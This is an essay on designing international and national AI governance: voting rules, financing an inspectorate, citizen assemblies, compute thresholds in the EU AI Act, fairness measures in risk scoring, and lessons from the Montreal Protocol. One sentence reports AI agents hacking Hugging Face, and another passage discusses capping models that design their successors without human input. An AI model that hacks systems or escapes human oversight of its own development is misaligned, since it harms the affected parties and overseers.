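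The veto works even when the American government supports a decision. In December 2023, governors with 92.86% of the voting power took part in approving a 50% increase in quotas, according to the IMF (2023). The increase also needed formal consent from members with 85% of the quotas. The IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2025) shows that 132 members with 72.78% had consented by late October 2025. China had consented, but the United States had not. The American quota is about 17.4%, so the other members cannot reach 85% without it. The US Treasury said it was committed to getting approval from Congress, but Lawder reported that a spending bill passed in March 2026 left the increase out.

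At the IAEA, the 35 states on the Board have one vote each, and most decisions need a simple majority of those voting. The outgoing Board fills about a third of the seats, mainly with the states most advanced in nuclear technology, and the full membership elects the rest. In June 2025 the Board voted 19 to three, with 11 abstentions, to find that Iran had broken its safeguards obligations. Russia and China voted against. A great power can therefore lose a vote, though the Board cannot punish anyone.

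The Security Council has 15 members. A decision needs nine votes in favour, and any of the five permanent members (the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France) can veto it. The Council's orders can bind every state.

| Voting rule | Needed to restrict the model | Could the US block it alone? | Could China? | Effect of the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General Assembly | Two-thirds of those voting | No | No | Recommendation |
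| IMF, major decisions | 85% of weighted votes | Yes | No | Binding within the IMF's treaty |
| IAEA Board | Majority of those voting | No | No | Demand, then referral to the Security Council |
| Security Council | Nine of 15 and no veto | Yes | Yes | Can bind all states |

In these cases, the United States cannot block the weaker decisions alone, but it can block the most binding ones. It has this power because powerful states seldom accept orders from a body whose decisions they cannot block. An AI treaty that copied the Security Council's voting rules could not restrict American or Chinese models without their own governments' consent. If it copied the IMF's current voting weights, the United States could protect its developers but China could not, so China would have little reason to join.

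Voting weights also become outdated. China's share of the world economy rose from 3.6% in 2000 to 17.7% in 2024, while its share of IMF votes stayed far behind. According to the Congressional Research Service's *China's Role in the International Financial Institutions* (2026), this gap is widely thought to have helped motivate China to create the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, where it has 26.4% of the votes. Computing power changes faster than GDP, so fixed weights in an AI body could be out of date within a few years.

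Weighting votes by computing power would be worse still. The United States has 75% of the computing power in the largest known clusters, so it could pass anything by simple majority. If decisions needed 85% of the votes, it could block anything, China with 15% would fall just short of a veto, and the two together could outvote everyone else. A double majority would be fairer, for example a majority of all members plus a majority of the ten or so states with the largest data centres, each with one vote. No single state could then block a decision, and small states could not impose one on those that would have to carry it out. The United States might well refuse to join under this rule, or under any other that gave it no veto.

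A treaty could also change what happens when nobody can agree. At the WTO, a panel's ruling that nobody appeals takes effect unless every member, including the winner, rejects it. An AI treaty could similarly restrict a model that fails an agreed test until a majority votes to release it. A minority could then block only the release. This would shift much of the power to whoever designs the test, so the members would have to vote on the test before they knew which model would fail it.

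### Who pays

International organisations have two main sources of income. Assessed contributions are dues that members must pay according to an agreed scale. Voluntary contributions are donations, and the donor often decides what the money is for.

The UN's regular budget for 2026 is about $3.45 billion. Each member's share depends mainly on its national income, and ranges from 0.001%, or about $35,000, to a maximum of 22% for the United States. China's share is about 20%. At the end of 2025, members owed a record sum of almost $1.6 billion, most of it owed by the United States, and in January 2026 Guterres warned governments of "imminent financial collapse". A state that falls two full years behind can lose its vote in the General Assembly, but a permanent member of the Security Council would keep its veto there.

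Dues are less secure than they look, but donations are usually even less secure. Fixed dues have recently covered only about a fifth of WHO's budget. After the United States announced in January 2025 that it would leave, WHO cut its planned budget for 2026 and 2027 by 21%, to $4.2 billion. If one of the UN Scientific Panel's few donors objected to a report, it could give nothing the next year without stating its objection.

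An AI inspectorate would be cheap by these standards. Suppose it cost $200 million a year, slightly more than nuclear safeguards did in 2014. On the UN scale, the United States would owe $44 million and China $40 million, small sums for either. The danger is that either country could withhold its share just after an inspection it disliked, and the inspectorate would have to dismiss a fifth of its staff.

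Fees would reduce this risk. The World Intellectual Property Organization, which handles international patent and trademark applications, gets more than nine-tenths of its income from applicants' fees. A levy of 0.04% on the $500 billion that four technology companies planned to invest in 2026 would raise $200 million. Member states would have to collect it by law, so that no company could stop paying in protest. But the inspectorate would earn more whenever the industry built more data centres, which would give it a financial reason not to stop a large project. Fixing its budget and putting any surplus from the levy into a reserve would weaken that incentive, and the reserve would cover a year or two of missing contributions.

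### Seats for companies, civil society and citizens

International organisations can give votes to groups other than governments. Since 1919, each member country of the International Labour Organization (ILO) has sent two delegates for its government, one for employers and one for workers, and all four vote independently. ICANN, the non-profit corporation that manages internet domain names, gives governments only an advisory role. Kerry and colleagues cite it as evidence that stakeholders can organise themselves internationally in a lasting way, though they concede that AI raises much broader questions of public policy than domain names do. Kerry himself worked on ICANN's current arrangement, first as an official and later as a lawyer.

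Companies have a strong claim to be heard because they know their models, but a developer with a vote could protect its own model or help to suspend a rival's. It would make more sense to let companies submit evidence and comment on draft standards, but exclude them from decisions about particular models. Campaign groups and independent researchers need a similar right to speak. They also need money for travel, because, as Cihon and colleagues point out, civil society suffers most when meetings multiply around the world. If company lobbyists are the only outsiders who can afford to attend every session, open participation could make capture by industry more likely.

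Others want ordinary citizens to take part. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026), an essay in the magazine *Noema*, proposes a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both AI companies and governments. Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale who has helped to run such assemblies in France, wrote it with Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador. They compare the AI race to a "stag hunt" rather than a simple prisoners' dilemma. In a stag hunt, hunters can catch a stag only if all of them hold their positions, and each is tempted to leave for a hare only if he doubts the others.

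In Barrett's ten-state example, the last state gains more by carrying on than by joining the other nine in restraint. In a stag hunt it would gain less by carrying on, because racing alone could cause a disaster that hits it too. It would then need only assurance that the others were keeping their promise. Landemore and Tang think this assurance requires verification and a witness whom all sides believe, and that a rival government would not believe evaluators hired by the companies. If they are right that the payoffs are those of a stag hunt, agreement is much easier than Barrett's model suggests. But a government that thinks disaster unlikely would still prefer the lead, even if a trusted witness confirmed that everyone else had slowed down.

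A month earlier, Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, had set out a way to reach a global assembly in three stages:

1. AI companies would use their chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what they want from AI, and produce a first draft of common principles within months.
2. Smaller groups would discuss and correct the draft online, with AI systems as moderators.
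3. Local and national assemblies, with referendums where possible, would send their results to a global citizens' assembly convened by the UN, which could confirm, change or replace the draft.

The final text would not be legally binding. Landemore expects it to gain weight over decades, as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights did, and thinks that states that refused to take part would risk being excluded from joint research and chip supplies. But the plan does not require anyone to exclude them, and the states that control the chips are the most likely to refuse.

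Parts of the plan have precedents. Meta gathered almost 6,500 people from 32 countries for online discussions in 2022, and Anthropic used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 users in 159 countries in one week in 2025. Both show that large consultations are technically possible, but they provide little evidence of how representative the results would be, because people who do not use chatbots would be missing from the first stage. Landemore herself cites an investigation by *The Economist* that found the values of 25 leading models were often more extreme than those of the average person in 88 countries, so the models could distort people's answers when summarising them. Weinberg (2026), of the Carnegie Endowment, thinks democratic institutions do not yet have the capacity to govern this kind of deliberation.

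An assembly of 1,000 people drawn by lot in proportion to population would have about 178 Indians, 172 Chinese and 42 Americans. It would represent humanity far better than any of the four voting rules above, but the United States, which has most of the computing power, would have only 4% of the seats. Members from authoritarian countries might also be unable to speak freely, and their governments could stop the organisers from choosing at random. A global assembly of 100 people on climate change presented its conclusions at the 2021 UN summit in Glasgow, but they had no visible effect on the agreement.

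Citizens would be better suited to a smaller task than setting the pace of frontier AI. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* (2026) suggests that an assembly could decide in advance what officials may do in an emergency, and review afterwards whether they acted legitimately. Governments could try this at the Global Dialogue, where the Citizens' Track on AI campaign is already asking for a formal place for citizens' deliberations.

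### Could a strong body become dangerous?

A body that could inspect every laboratory and stop any model would be valuable to whoever controlled it. It might suspend one company's model as a favour to another, pass trade secrets to a friendly government or declare an emergency to keep its powers. Existing organisations give some grounds for this fear, and suggest that a country can exert influence without a formal majority. The Congressional Research Service cites studies suggesting that American allies get better terms from the international financial institutions, as well as reports that Chinese officials pressed the World Bank to improve their country's rating in a prominent publication.

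Capture can happen in a regime complex too. Cihon and colleagues observe that a single body is easier to lobby because it gives lobbyists one target, but that only the richest countries and companies can send people to every meeting of every body. A central organisation under close public scrutiny might be harder to capture than a technical committee that journalists don't cover.

The objection also has to account for how concentrated power already is. A few companies, under two governments, decide which frontier models the rest of the world will live with. A body that could only delay those decisions would probably spread power more widely. A body that owned the best models, as the MAGIC proposal envisages, would concentrate power much further, because it could use the models as well as forbid them to others. An inspectorate should therefore not develop frontier models or hold copies of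 them for longer than a test requires.

Its powers could also be divided among inspectors who establish the facts, an elected board that decides on restrictions, and a separate court that hears the developer's appeal within a fixed time. Someone who wanted to misuse these powers would then need to influence all three. This division would slow decisions, so the board would need the power to suspend a model for a few weeks while the court considered the case.

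Cihon and colleagues suggest regular renegotiation and "sunset clauses", under which a rule or an institution expires unless its members renew it. These measures can end a body that has outlived its purpose, but they also let any member with a veto end one that still works by blocking its renewal. From 2009 a panel of experts monitored the UN's sanctions on North Korea under a mandate that the Security Council renewed every year. In March 2024 Russia, which the panel had been investigating over arms deals with North Korea, vetoed the renewal. The sanctions stayed in force, but the panel had to stop work at the end of April. An AI treaty should therefore let each restriction on a model expire after perhaps six months unless the board renews it, but let the inspectors continue until a majority votes to end their mandate.

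## What law, computer science, economics and social science each contribute

Voting rules settle who can restrict an AI model, but someone also has to write the restriction as a number or test that officials can apply. Engineers or lawyers working alone would probably get it wrong. Examples of such restrictions include the limit on training compute in the EU's AI Act and the demand that programs which score people for risk treat different groups fairly.

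### The EU's compute threshold

The AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", chiefly models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced ones. It presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has such capabilities, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. These developers must test their models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

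A common estimate of training compute needs only two figures, both of which the developer can plan in advance:

training compute (FLOP) ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the pieces of text, often parts of words, from which it learns. The 6 comes from the arithmetic of training. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter. For a model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

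6 × 10^11 × (1.5 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^24 FLOP

This is just below the threshold. With 20 trillion tokens, the total is 1.2 × 10^25 and the presumption applies. The model reaches the threshold at about 16.7 trillion tokens, with no special change in its abilities at that point.

The formula should count only the parameters a model uses for each token, which in many recent models are a fraction of the total. A model with a trillion parameters that uses 50 billion at a time needs 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train on 15 trillion tokens, half as much as the model above, although it is ten times larger. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that it is unclear how to measure FLOP for different types of system. Regulators also depend on the figures companies report. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found that no regulator had an independent technical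 way to check them. Inspectors might one day provide such a check by counting chips.

### How well compute tracks capability

Compute became a popular proxy because models have improved in a fairly regular way as developers increased parameters, data and compute together. Developers can also calculate compute before training starts, when there is no model to test yet.

But the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling. Scher and colleagues cite a threefold drop each year. At that rate, matching a model that took 10^25 FLOP in December 2023, when EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act, now takes about 4 × 10^23 FLOP (10^25 ÷ 27). Developers can also train a small model on a large one's answers, a method called distillation, to give it much of the large model's ability at a fraction of the cost.

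Thresholds also leave out the compute that models use to reason about a user's question. *Beyond Training* (2026) compared the existing rules and found that none imposes a duty based on that compute.

According to *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), about 30 publicly available models had been trained with more than 10^25 FLOP as of April 2025, two of them with more than 10^26. The paper forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028.

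These trends justify opposite changes to the threshold, depending on the law's purpose. The threshold should rise if the law is meant to single out the most advanced models, because ordinary models now exceed it, but fall if the law is meant to catch every model that could help someone build a biological weapon, because smaller training runs reach the same ability each year. Computer scientists can measure both trends, but they cannot tell legislators which purpose to choose.

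The AI Act's wording points towards raising the threshold, since it compares each model with the most advanced ones. MIRI's draft treaty sets a much lower limit, based on absolute danger. Of the eight proposals for international agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, four would prohibit training above a specified amount of compute. The lowest limit is 10^24 FLOP and the highest is 10^27, a thousandfold difference. Some of this difference comes from different estimates of the danger, and some from different views of what a limit is for.

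### What the legal form adds

Lawyers have good reasons to accept a compute threshold that is slightly wrong. A company about to spend tens of millions of dollars wants to know beforehand which rules will apply. According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, the considerations for officials who recommend changes to the definitions in California's frontier AI law include whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, how simple the question is to answer and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Compute does well on the first two. A test of the finished model would come closer to measuring what people worry about, but the developer would learn the result only after paying for the training.

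The AI Act therefore uses 10^25 FLOP as a presumption, a legal device that treats one fact as proof of another until somebody shows otherwise. The procedure, as the European Commission describes it, works like this:

1. The developer notifies the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that the model will reach it.
2. It can argue in the notification that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. Lawyers call this rebutting the presumption.
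3. If the Commission agrees, the extra duties end once it has told the developer. If it disagrees, they apply from the moment the model reached the threshold, so a developer gains nothing by making a weak argument to buy time.
4. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists.

This corrects for some weaknesses of compute as a measure, and it puts the burden of proof on the company, which has the model and the test results. But the Commission needs staff who can tell a good technical argument from a bad one.

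The Commission must adjust the threshold when technology makes this necessary, and can do so through a "delegated act", which is faster than passing a new law. The Act contains no formula for the adjustment, and governments disagree about it. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany had pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their companies. Experts including Yoshua Bengio supported a revision. According to Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, the Commission had still not committed to a revision by April 2026, although tens of models were likely to cross the threshold within months.

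The threshold was still 10^25 in September 2026, and it now has consequences. Since 2 August, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

The Commission has some reason to be cautious, because companies plan large training runs well ahead and frequent changes to the threshold would make planning harder. One alternative is to cover every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecast that this would capture a fairly steady 14 to 16 new models a year. But a developer could then escape its duties because a rival had trained a bigger model, even though its own model was no safer. That would be acceptable in a law meant to cover only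 the most advanced models, but it would defeat the purpose of a law meant to cover dangerous ones.

### How companies respond

Economists expect companies to change their behaviour when a rule begins at a fixed number. In France, where several labour rules start at 50 employees, economists have found far more companies with 49 employees than with 50. An AI developer that had planned to train a model on 20 trillion tokens could similarly stop at 16 trillion and stay at 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP. The model would be slightly worse, but the developer would avoid the extra duties. Outsiders would struggle to tell, because most leading developers no longer publish their training compute.

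Whether stopping early pays depends on the cost of compliance. At the speed and rental price used earlier for an H100, a run of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP takes about 8.3 million chip-hours and costs $21 million. If the extra duties cost a hypothetical $2 million, they would add almost a tenth to the cost of this run, but only about 0.1% to the $1.7 billion cost of a run of 10^27 FLOP.

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, raised a similar objection on 30 November 2026 to a proposed American safety cutoff at 10^25 FLOP. He said the cutoff could burden smaller developers and give better-funded ones an advantage, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). He estimated the leading models at roughly 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the cutoff.

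Sacks is right that fixed costs weigh more on small companies, but the benefits of the duties also matter. If a serious accident would cause $1 billion of damage, duties that cost $2 million are worth having if they reduce its probability by more than 0.2 percentage points. An economist can do this calculation but must get the probability from people who test models, and they may be unwilling to give one. For a model well behind the frontier, the reduction is probably smaller, because anyone planning harm could use a better model instead.

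American states have tried another way to limit the cost. California's law covers models above 10^26 FLOP but applies its strictest rules only to developers with at least $500 million in revenue, according to the Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026). New York adopted California's language in March 2026, and Illinois has matched it. The revenue condition protects small companies, but revenue is a poor guide to danger. A start-up with billions from investors and few customers could train a leading model and avoid the strictest rules. New York's law originally covered distilled models too, but the March amendments removed them, making the compute threshold easier to avoid.

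The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that worries about excessive regulation, wants a federal agency to develop a definition based on dangerous capabilities and update it regularly. The rules would then cover fewer harmless models and miss fewer dangerous ones. But companies would lose some of the early certainty that California's criteria are meant to provide, and they would have a new reason to make their models do badly on the agency's tests.

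### Harm far below the threshold

Social scientists study whom AI has harmed so far, and many of the worst cases involved very little computing. Tallberg and colleagues give two examples from welfare systems. Australia's "Robodebt" scheme was supposed to find mistaken social security payments, but the government had to cancel 400,000 wrongly issued debts. In the Netherlands, an algorithm led the authorities to demand repayment of child benefits from families who owed nothing. The demands pushed tens of thousands of families into poverty and forced the government to resign.

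Under Robodebt, the Australian government estimated a person's fortnightly earnings by dividing their annual income by 26. Someone who had worked for half the year and claimed benefits for the other half therefore appeared to have earned wages while on benefits. A pocket calculator could do this calculation, so no compute threshold, however low, could have caught it.

Defenders of compute thresholds can answer that the thresholds were never meant to address discrimination or surveillance. The Center for Data Innovation wants laws on frontier AI to stay narrow and leave those harms to laws on how people use AI. This division is sensible because a welfare office and a frontier developer need different rules, but it protects people only if the laws on use are in force. The AI Act has separate rules for "high-risk" uses, which include decisions about public benefits. The European Parliament's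 *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that in 2026 the EU postponed these rules to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI in products such as machinery, partly because the technical standards were late. The rules for general-purpose models stayed on schedule, according to the National Law Review.

The Commission can therefore already fine the developer of a very large model, while the high-risk rules do not yet bind an office that uses a small program to decide who gets benefits. Other laws, including data protection law, do apply to that office. But someone who looked only at compute would not notice that the EU had delayed the rules that most directly address harms that have already happened.

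Social science also offers ways to find harm that developers miss. *Global AI Governance* (Zhong, Do and colleagues, 2025) analyses a discussion between a lawyer, a representative of a non-governmental organisation and a researcher who studies how people use computers. The researcher described how ordinary users had exposed bias in Twitter's photo-cropping program. They noticed what it did to pictures of people like themselves, without testing the model in a laboratory.

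### When risk scores cannot be fair in every sense

Some American courts use computer programs to estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica examined one such program, COMPAS, in Broward County, Florida. Among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, the program had rated 44.9% of Black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23.5% of white defendants. The company behind COMPAS replied that a high score predicted reoffending about equally well for both groups, and both sides' figures were broadly right.

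The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova explained in 2017 how this was possible, using an equation that holds for any such program and any group:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

- p is the base rate, the share of the group who reoffend.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people flagged as high risk who do reoffend.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the program fails to flag.
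- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of people who do not reoffend but whom the program flags anyway.

Suppose a program has a PPV of 0.7 and an FNR of 0.3 for each of two groups of 1,000 people. In group A, 500 people reoffend, and the program flags 70% of them, or 350. Those 350 are 70% of everyone it flags, so it flags 500 people in total and is wrong about 150, which is 30% of the 500 who do not reoffend. In group B, 300 people reoffend. The program flags 210 of them and wrongly flags 90 others, about 13% of the 700 who do not reoffend. People who do not reoffend are therefore more than twice as likely to be flagged in group A as in group B.

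Better engineering cannot remove this difference unless the program stops flagging anyone wrongly. As long as the base rates differ and the program makes such mistakes, at least one of the three measures must differ between the groups. The designers can choose which one:

| What the program keeps equal | What differs | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPV at 70%, FNR at 30% | FPR | 30% | 13% |
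| FNR at 30%, FPR at 30% | PPV | 70% | 50% |
| PPV at 70%, FPR at 13% | FNR | 70% | 30% |

With the second option, half of the people flagged in group B would not have reoffended. With the third, the program misses 350 of the 500 reoffenders in group A.

Mathematics shows that somebody has to choose between the rows, but it gives no reason to prefer one. The better choice depends partly on what happens to the people the program flags. If they go to jail, a false flag puts an innocent person there, so there is a strong ethical case for equal false positive rates. If they get help finding a job, it matters more that the program does not overlook people who need it.

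Law can also rule out an option that mathematics allows. To equalise false positive rates, a court would usually have to apply different cut-off scores to the two groups. If the groups are defined by race, American law may treat this as discrimination, even if the purpose is fairness.

An economist would try to weigh the errors against each other. Suppose that jailing someone who would not have reoffended is four times as bad as releasing someone who does. The court should then jail only people whose probability of reoffending is above 80%, because below that the expected harm from jail is greater than from release. The number four is a moral judgement that cannot be derived from economics.

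Social scientists may question the base rates themselves, because courts know only which reoffenders the police catch. Suppose half of each group reoffends, but the police catch every reoffender in group A, where they patrol heavily, and only 60% in group B. The records then show base rates of 0.5 and 0.3, as in the example, although the true rates are equal. Chouldechova's equation still holds for the recorded figures, but a designer who balanced them would be working with rates of getting caught rather than rates of reoffending.

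If an international standard required only that risk scores be "fair", one country's regulator could approve a program based on its positive predictive value while another banned the same program because of its false positive rate, and neither would have made a technical mistake. A standards committee could prevent this by picking one measure, but its engineers would then be making a political choice for every country that adopted the standard.

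### The argument from forced choices

Compute thresholds and risk scores are both instances of a more general argument:

1. To apply a rule, officials need something they can measure, such as compute or an error rate.
2. No available measure delivers everything that people want from the rule, and technical work shows which combinations are out of reach.
3. Technical work does not show which of the remaining options is best. That depends on what the law allows, who suffers from the errors and how people respond to the rule.
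4. People who choose without knowing the technical limits may demand something impossible, or make the choice without noticing.
5. A good rule therefore takes technical knowledge and legal and ethical judgement together. It also takes economics where people will try to avoid the rule, and social science where the data may misrepresent those it affects.

The second premise has a mathematical proof for risk scores. For compute it rests only on experience, and someone may yet find a measure that is early, simple, verifiable and accurate. Some forced choices are also too small to matter. With base rates of 0.50 and 0.48, the false positive rates in the example would be 30% and about 28%, and few people would think that difference justifies convening a panel of experts.

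Lawyers and philosophers can tell a parliament which options are lawful and the reasons for each, but the third premise does not give them the right to decide. That right belongs to people whom voters can remove. The argument also does not require every discipline for every rule. For example, limiting how much electricity a data centre may use requires little philosophy.

### Whether specialists could work one after another

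A sceptic can accept all five steps and still see no need for specialists from different fields to work together. Chouldechova proved her result without a lawyer's help. A parliament can read it, choose a measure of fairness and pass the choice to engineers, who build the program. Each specialist does what they are trained to do, and nobody spends months learning another field's vocabulary.

This is largely convincing for risk scores, because the result fits in one line and a judge can understand the table above without being able to derive it. The main danger is that the specialists contribute in the wrong order. Courts, for example, were already using COMPAS when Chouldechova explained what it could and could not equalise.

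Working in sequence is less suitable when one specialist's answer changes another's question. Computer scientists cannot recommend a compute threshold until lawyers have said whether it should catch the most advanced models or the dangerous ones. Once the threshold exists, economists predict that developers will put more effort into distillation and better data if staying below 10^25 FLOP brings a reward. Researchers measured the link between compute and capability on models whose developers had no legal reason to save compute, so the old measurements will then understate what a model below the threshold can do. Erdélyi and Goldsmith make a related point about regulation in general, describing writing rules as a small part of a process that runs from detecting a problem to enforcing the rules and continually adapting them.

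Specialists could still take turns over several rounds, which would work if each round were quick. The EU has not changed its threshold since negotiators agreed on it in 2023, but that is weak evidence against taking turns. The delay may have more to do with governments wanting to protect their companies than with poor communication between specialists.

On 18 November 2026, California published recommendations that would, among other things, give the state power to cap "recursive self-improvement". *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) describes this as a scenario in which a model can design its own successor "without human input". If a lawyer copied those words into a bill, a company could have an employee approve each design the model produced and say that a human had contributed. To prevent this, computer scientists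 would have to explain what kind of contribution makes a real difference, and lawyers would have to say whether an inspector could prove that it was missing. Neither group can complete the definition alone, because a technically exact one might be impossible to prove, and one that is easy to prove might fail to restrict any company. The state consulted four outside experts, whose work covers law, technology, social science and public policy, but the public summary does not define what counts as human input.

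A legal definition can miss the events it was expected to cover. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, the state said the incident did not meet the reporting threshold in its 2025 law. A lack of technical advice may not have been the cause, since politicians can reject a definition that specialists agree is good. The governor had vetoed an earlier, broader bill, which its sponsor, Scott Wiener, thinks was a mistake.

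The three speakers Zhong and colleagues studied favoured working together from the beginning. The lawyer wanted a shared way of thinking, not just translated terms, and the computer researcher wanted other disciplines involved as soon as developers decide what a system is for. But the organisers had chosen the speakers for a discussion across disciplines, none of them was an economist, and the study did not compare joint work with work in sequence. Their advice is most persuasive for rules like California's cap, because nobody has yet defined its central term and those it regulates could profit from a loose definition. Where the terms are settled and the data are sound, a clear memo from one specialist to the next may be enough.

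## How institutions combine disciplines, and what it costs

Chemists, engineers, economists and lawyers all contributed to the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer and the usual example of disciplines collaborating on an international rule. Most of them worked separately and passed their results on, as a sceptic of joint work would recommend. But a few tasks required people from several fields to work together, and those tasks helped governments tighten the limits quickly.

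### From chemistry to law

Ozone in the upper atmosphere absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases that manufacturers used in refrigerators, foams and spray cans, could destroy it. CFCs are so stable that they drift up intact, until ultraviolet light splits off their chlorine atoms. Each chlorine atom then goes through two reactions:

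Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The reaction leaves the chlorine atom unchanged, so it can go on to destroy more ozone molecules, perhaps tens of thousands. A small amount of CFCs can therefore do a lot of damage.

In March 1985 governments adopted the Vienna Convention, which calls for cooperation on research and monitoring but requires no cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2023). That May, British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station at Halley Bay had fallen by about 40% since the mid-1970s. Researchers had not established the cause when governments signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. Measurements from an aircraft that flew into the ozone hole that month pointed to chlorine, but the team did not announce its first results until two weeks after the signing.

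The lawyers needed a way to add up gases that do different amounts of damage. Chemists supplied one, the ozone-depleting potential, which compares the ozone that a kilogram of a gas destroys with the ozone that a kilogram of CFC-11 destroys. CFC-113, a solvent, has a value of 0.8. Under the *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987), a country's consumption is its production plus imports minus exports, and officials weight each gas by its potential. For a country that consumes 1,000 tonnes of CFC-11 and 500 tonnes of CFC-113:

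1,000 × 1.0 + 500 × 0.8 = 1,400 weighted tonnes

A 50% cut leaves 700. The country could keep all its CFC-113 and cut CFC-11 to 300 tonnes, or choose another mix. With one number from chemistry, lawyers could define a precise duty and companies could find the least expensive way to meet it.

The parties can use an "adjustment", which needs no ratification, to tighten limits on gases the treaty already covers. They must first try to reach consensus. If they fail, two-thirds of those voting can decide, provided they include a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others. The decision normally binds every party six months after notification, including those that voted against it. An earlier rule required the two-thirds to represent at least half of total consumption, which favoured the biggest users. Adding a new gas requires an amendment, which applies only to states that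 ratify it.

By 2018 the parties had adjusted the treaty seven times and amended it five times. The original text would have let an industrialised country consume 80% of its 1986 level of CFCs in 1996. The 1990 adjustments lowered this limit to 50%, and the 1992 adjustments lowered it to zero, except for uses the parties considered essential, such as asthma inhalers.

### The three panels

The parties based these decisions on reports from expert panels, which must assess the evidence at least every four years:

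- The Scientific Assessment Panel measures the gases and the ozone layer, and predicts how both will change.
- The Environmental Effects Assessment Panel studies what extra ultraviolet light does to health, crops and materials.
- The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel works out which substitutes exist, what they cost and how soon industry could adopt them.

Governments set up separate panels for technology and economics in 1989 and merged them a year later. The merger makes sense because judging how quickly a country could ban a refrigerant requires both disciplines. An engineer knows whether existing compressors would fail with the new gas, and an economist can estimate what it would cost to replace them early.

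Many members of this panel's committees came from companies that used the chemicals. Edward Parson, in his history *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), gives them much of the credit for the rapid cuts. Before 1987, negotiators had argued about what was feasible without any assessment that both sides trusted. The committees brought together engineers who solved practical problems while assessing them and then took the solutions back to their employers. The risk is that a company will favour the substitute it sells. Competitors on the same committee can expose some of this bias, but not if they all profit from a slower timetable.

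The experts advise but do not set policy. In November 2026 the technology and economics panel estimated that developing countries would need between $1.230 billion and $1.692 billion from the treaty's fund for 2027 to 2029, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). The Ozone Secretariat says governments agreed on $695 million, including $335 million carried over from earlier years. That is 41% to 57% of the estimate, though the Secretariat calls it adequate.

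The panels also did not prevent the conflict with climate policy over hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs). World production and consumption of these gases did not peak until 2023, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026).

### How states joined, and what the treaty achieved

The Montreal Protocol barred its members from importing CFCs from non-members from 1990, and from exporting CFCs to them from 1993. A country that stayed out would lose suppliers and customers. The members also considered banning imports from non-members of goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with CFC-113. In 1993 they decided this was not feasible, because customs officers could not tell such goods from others. Import bans on goods made with uncertified AI models would have the same weakness.

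Developing countries had ten extra years to comply, but this was not enough for China and India, which expected many more of their people to buy refrigerators and wanted richer countries to pay for the switch. In 1990 the parties created the Multilateral Fund, which covers the extra cost of replacing the chemicals in developing countries. China joined the treaty in 1991 and India in 1992. The trade bans and the fund came at almost the same time, so it is hard to say which mattered more. The treaty now has 198 parties, including every UN member state.

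The Ozone Secretariat reported in November 2026 that the parties have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances. The ozone layer recovers more slowly because the gases last for decades. Over Antarctica, their concentration has fallen about a third of the way from its peak around 2000 to its level before the ozone hole appeared, according to the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. If current policies continue, ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. These dates come from the 2022 assessment and may change with the next one, whose full text is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

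A single year's ozone hole can be misleading. WMO (2026) ranks the 2025 hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, but the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years. NOAA (2026), the American agency that monitors the atmosphere, attributes the 2026 hole's size to an unusually strong polar vortex. That hole averaged 25 million square kilometres, and would have been about 3.5 million larger without the fall in ozone-depleting gases since 2000.

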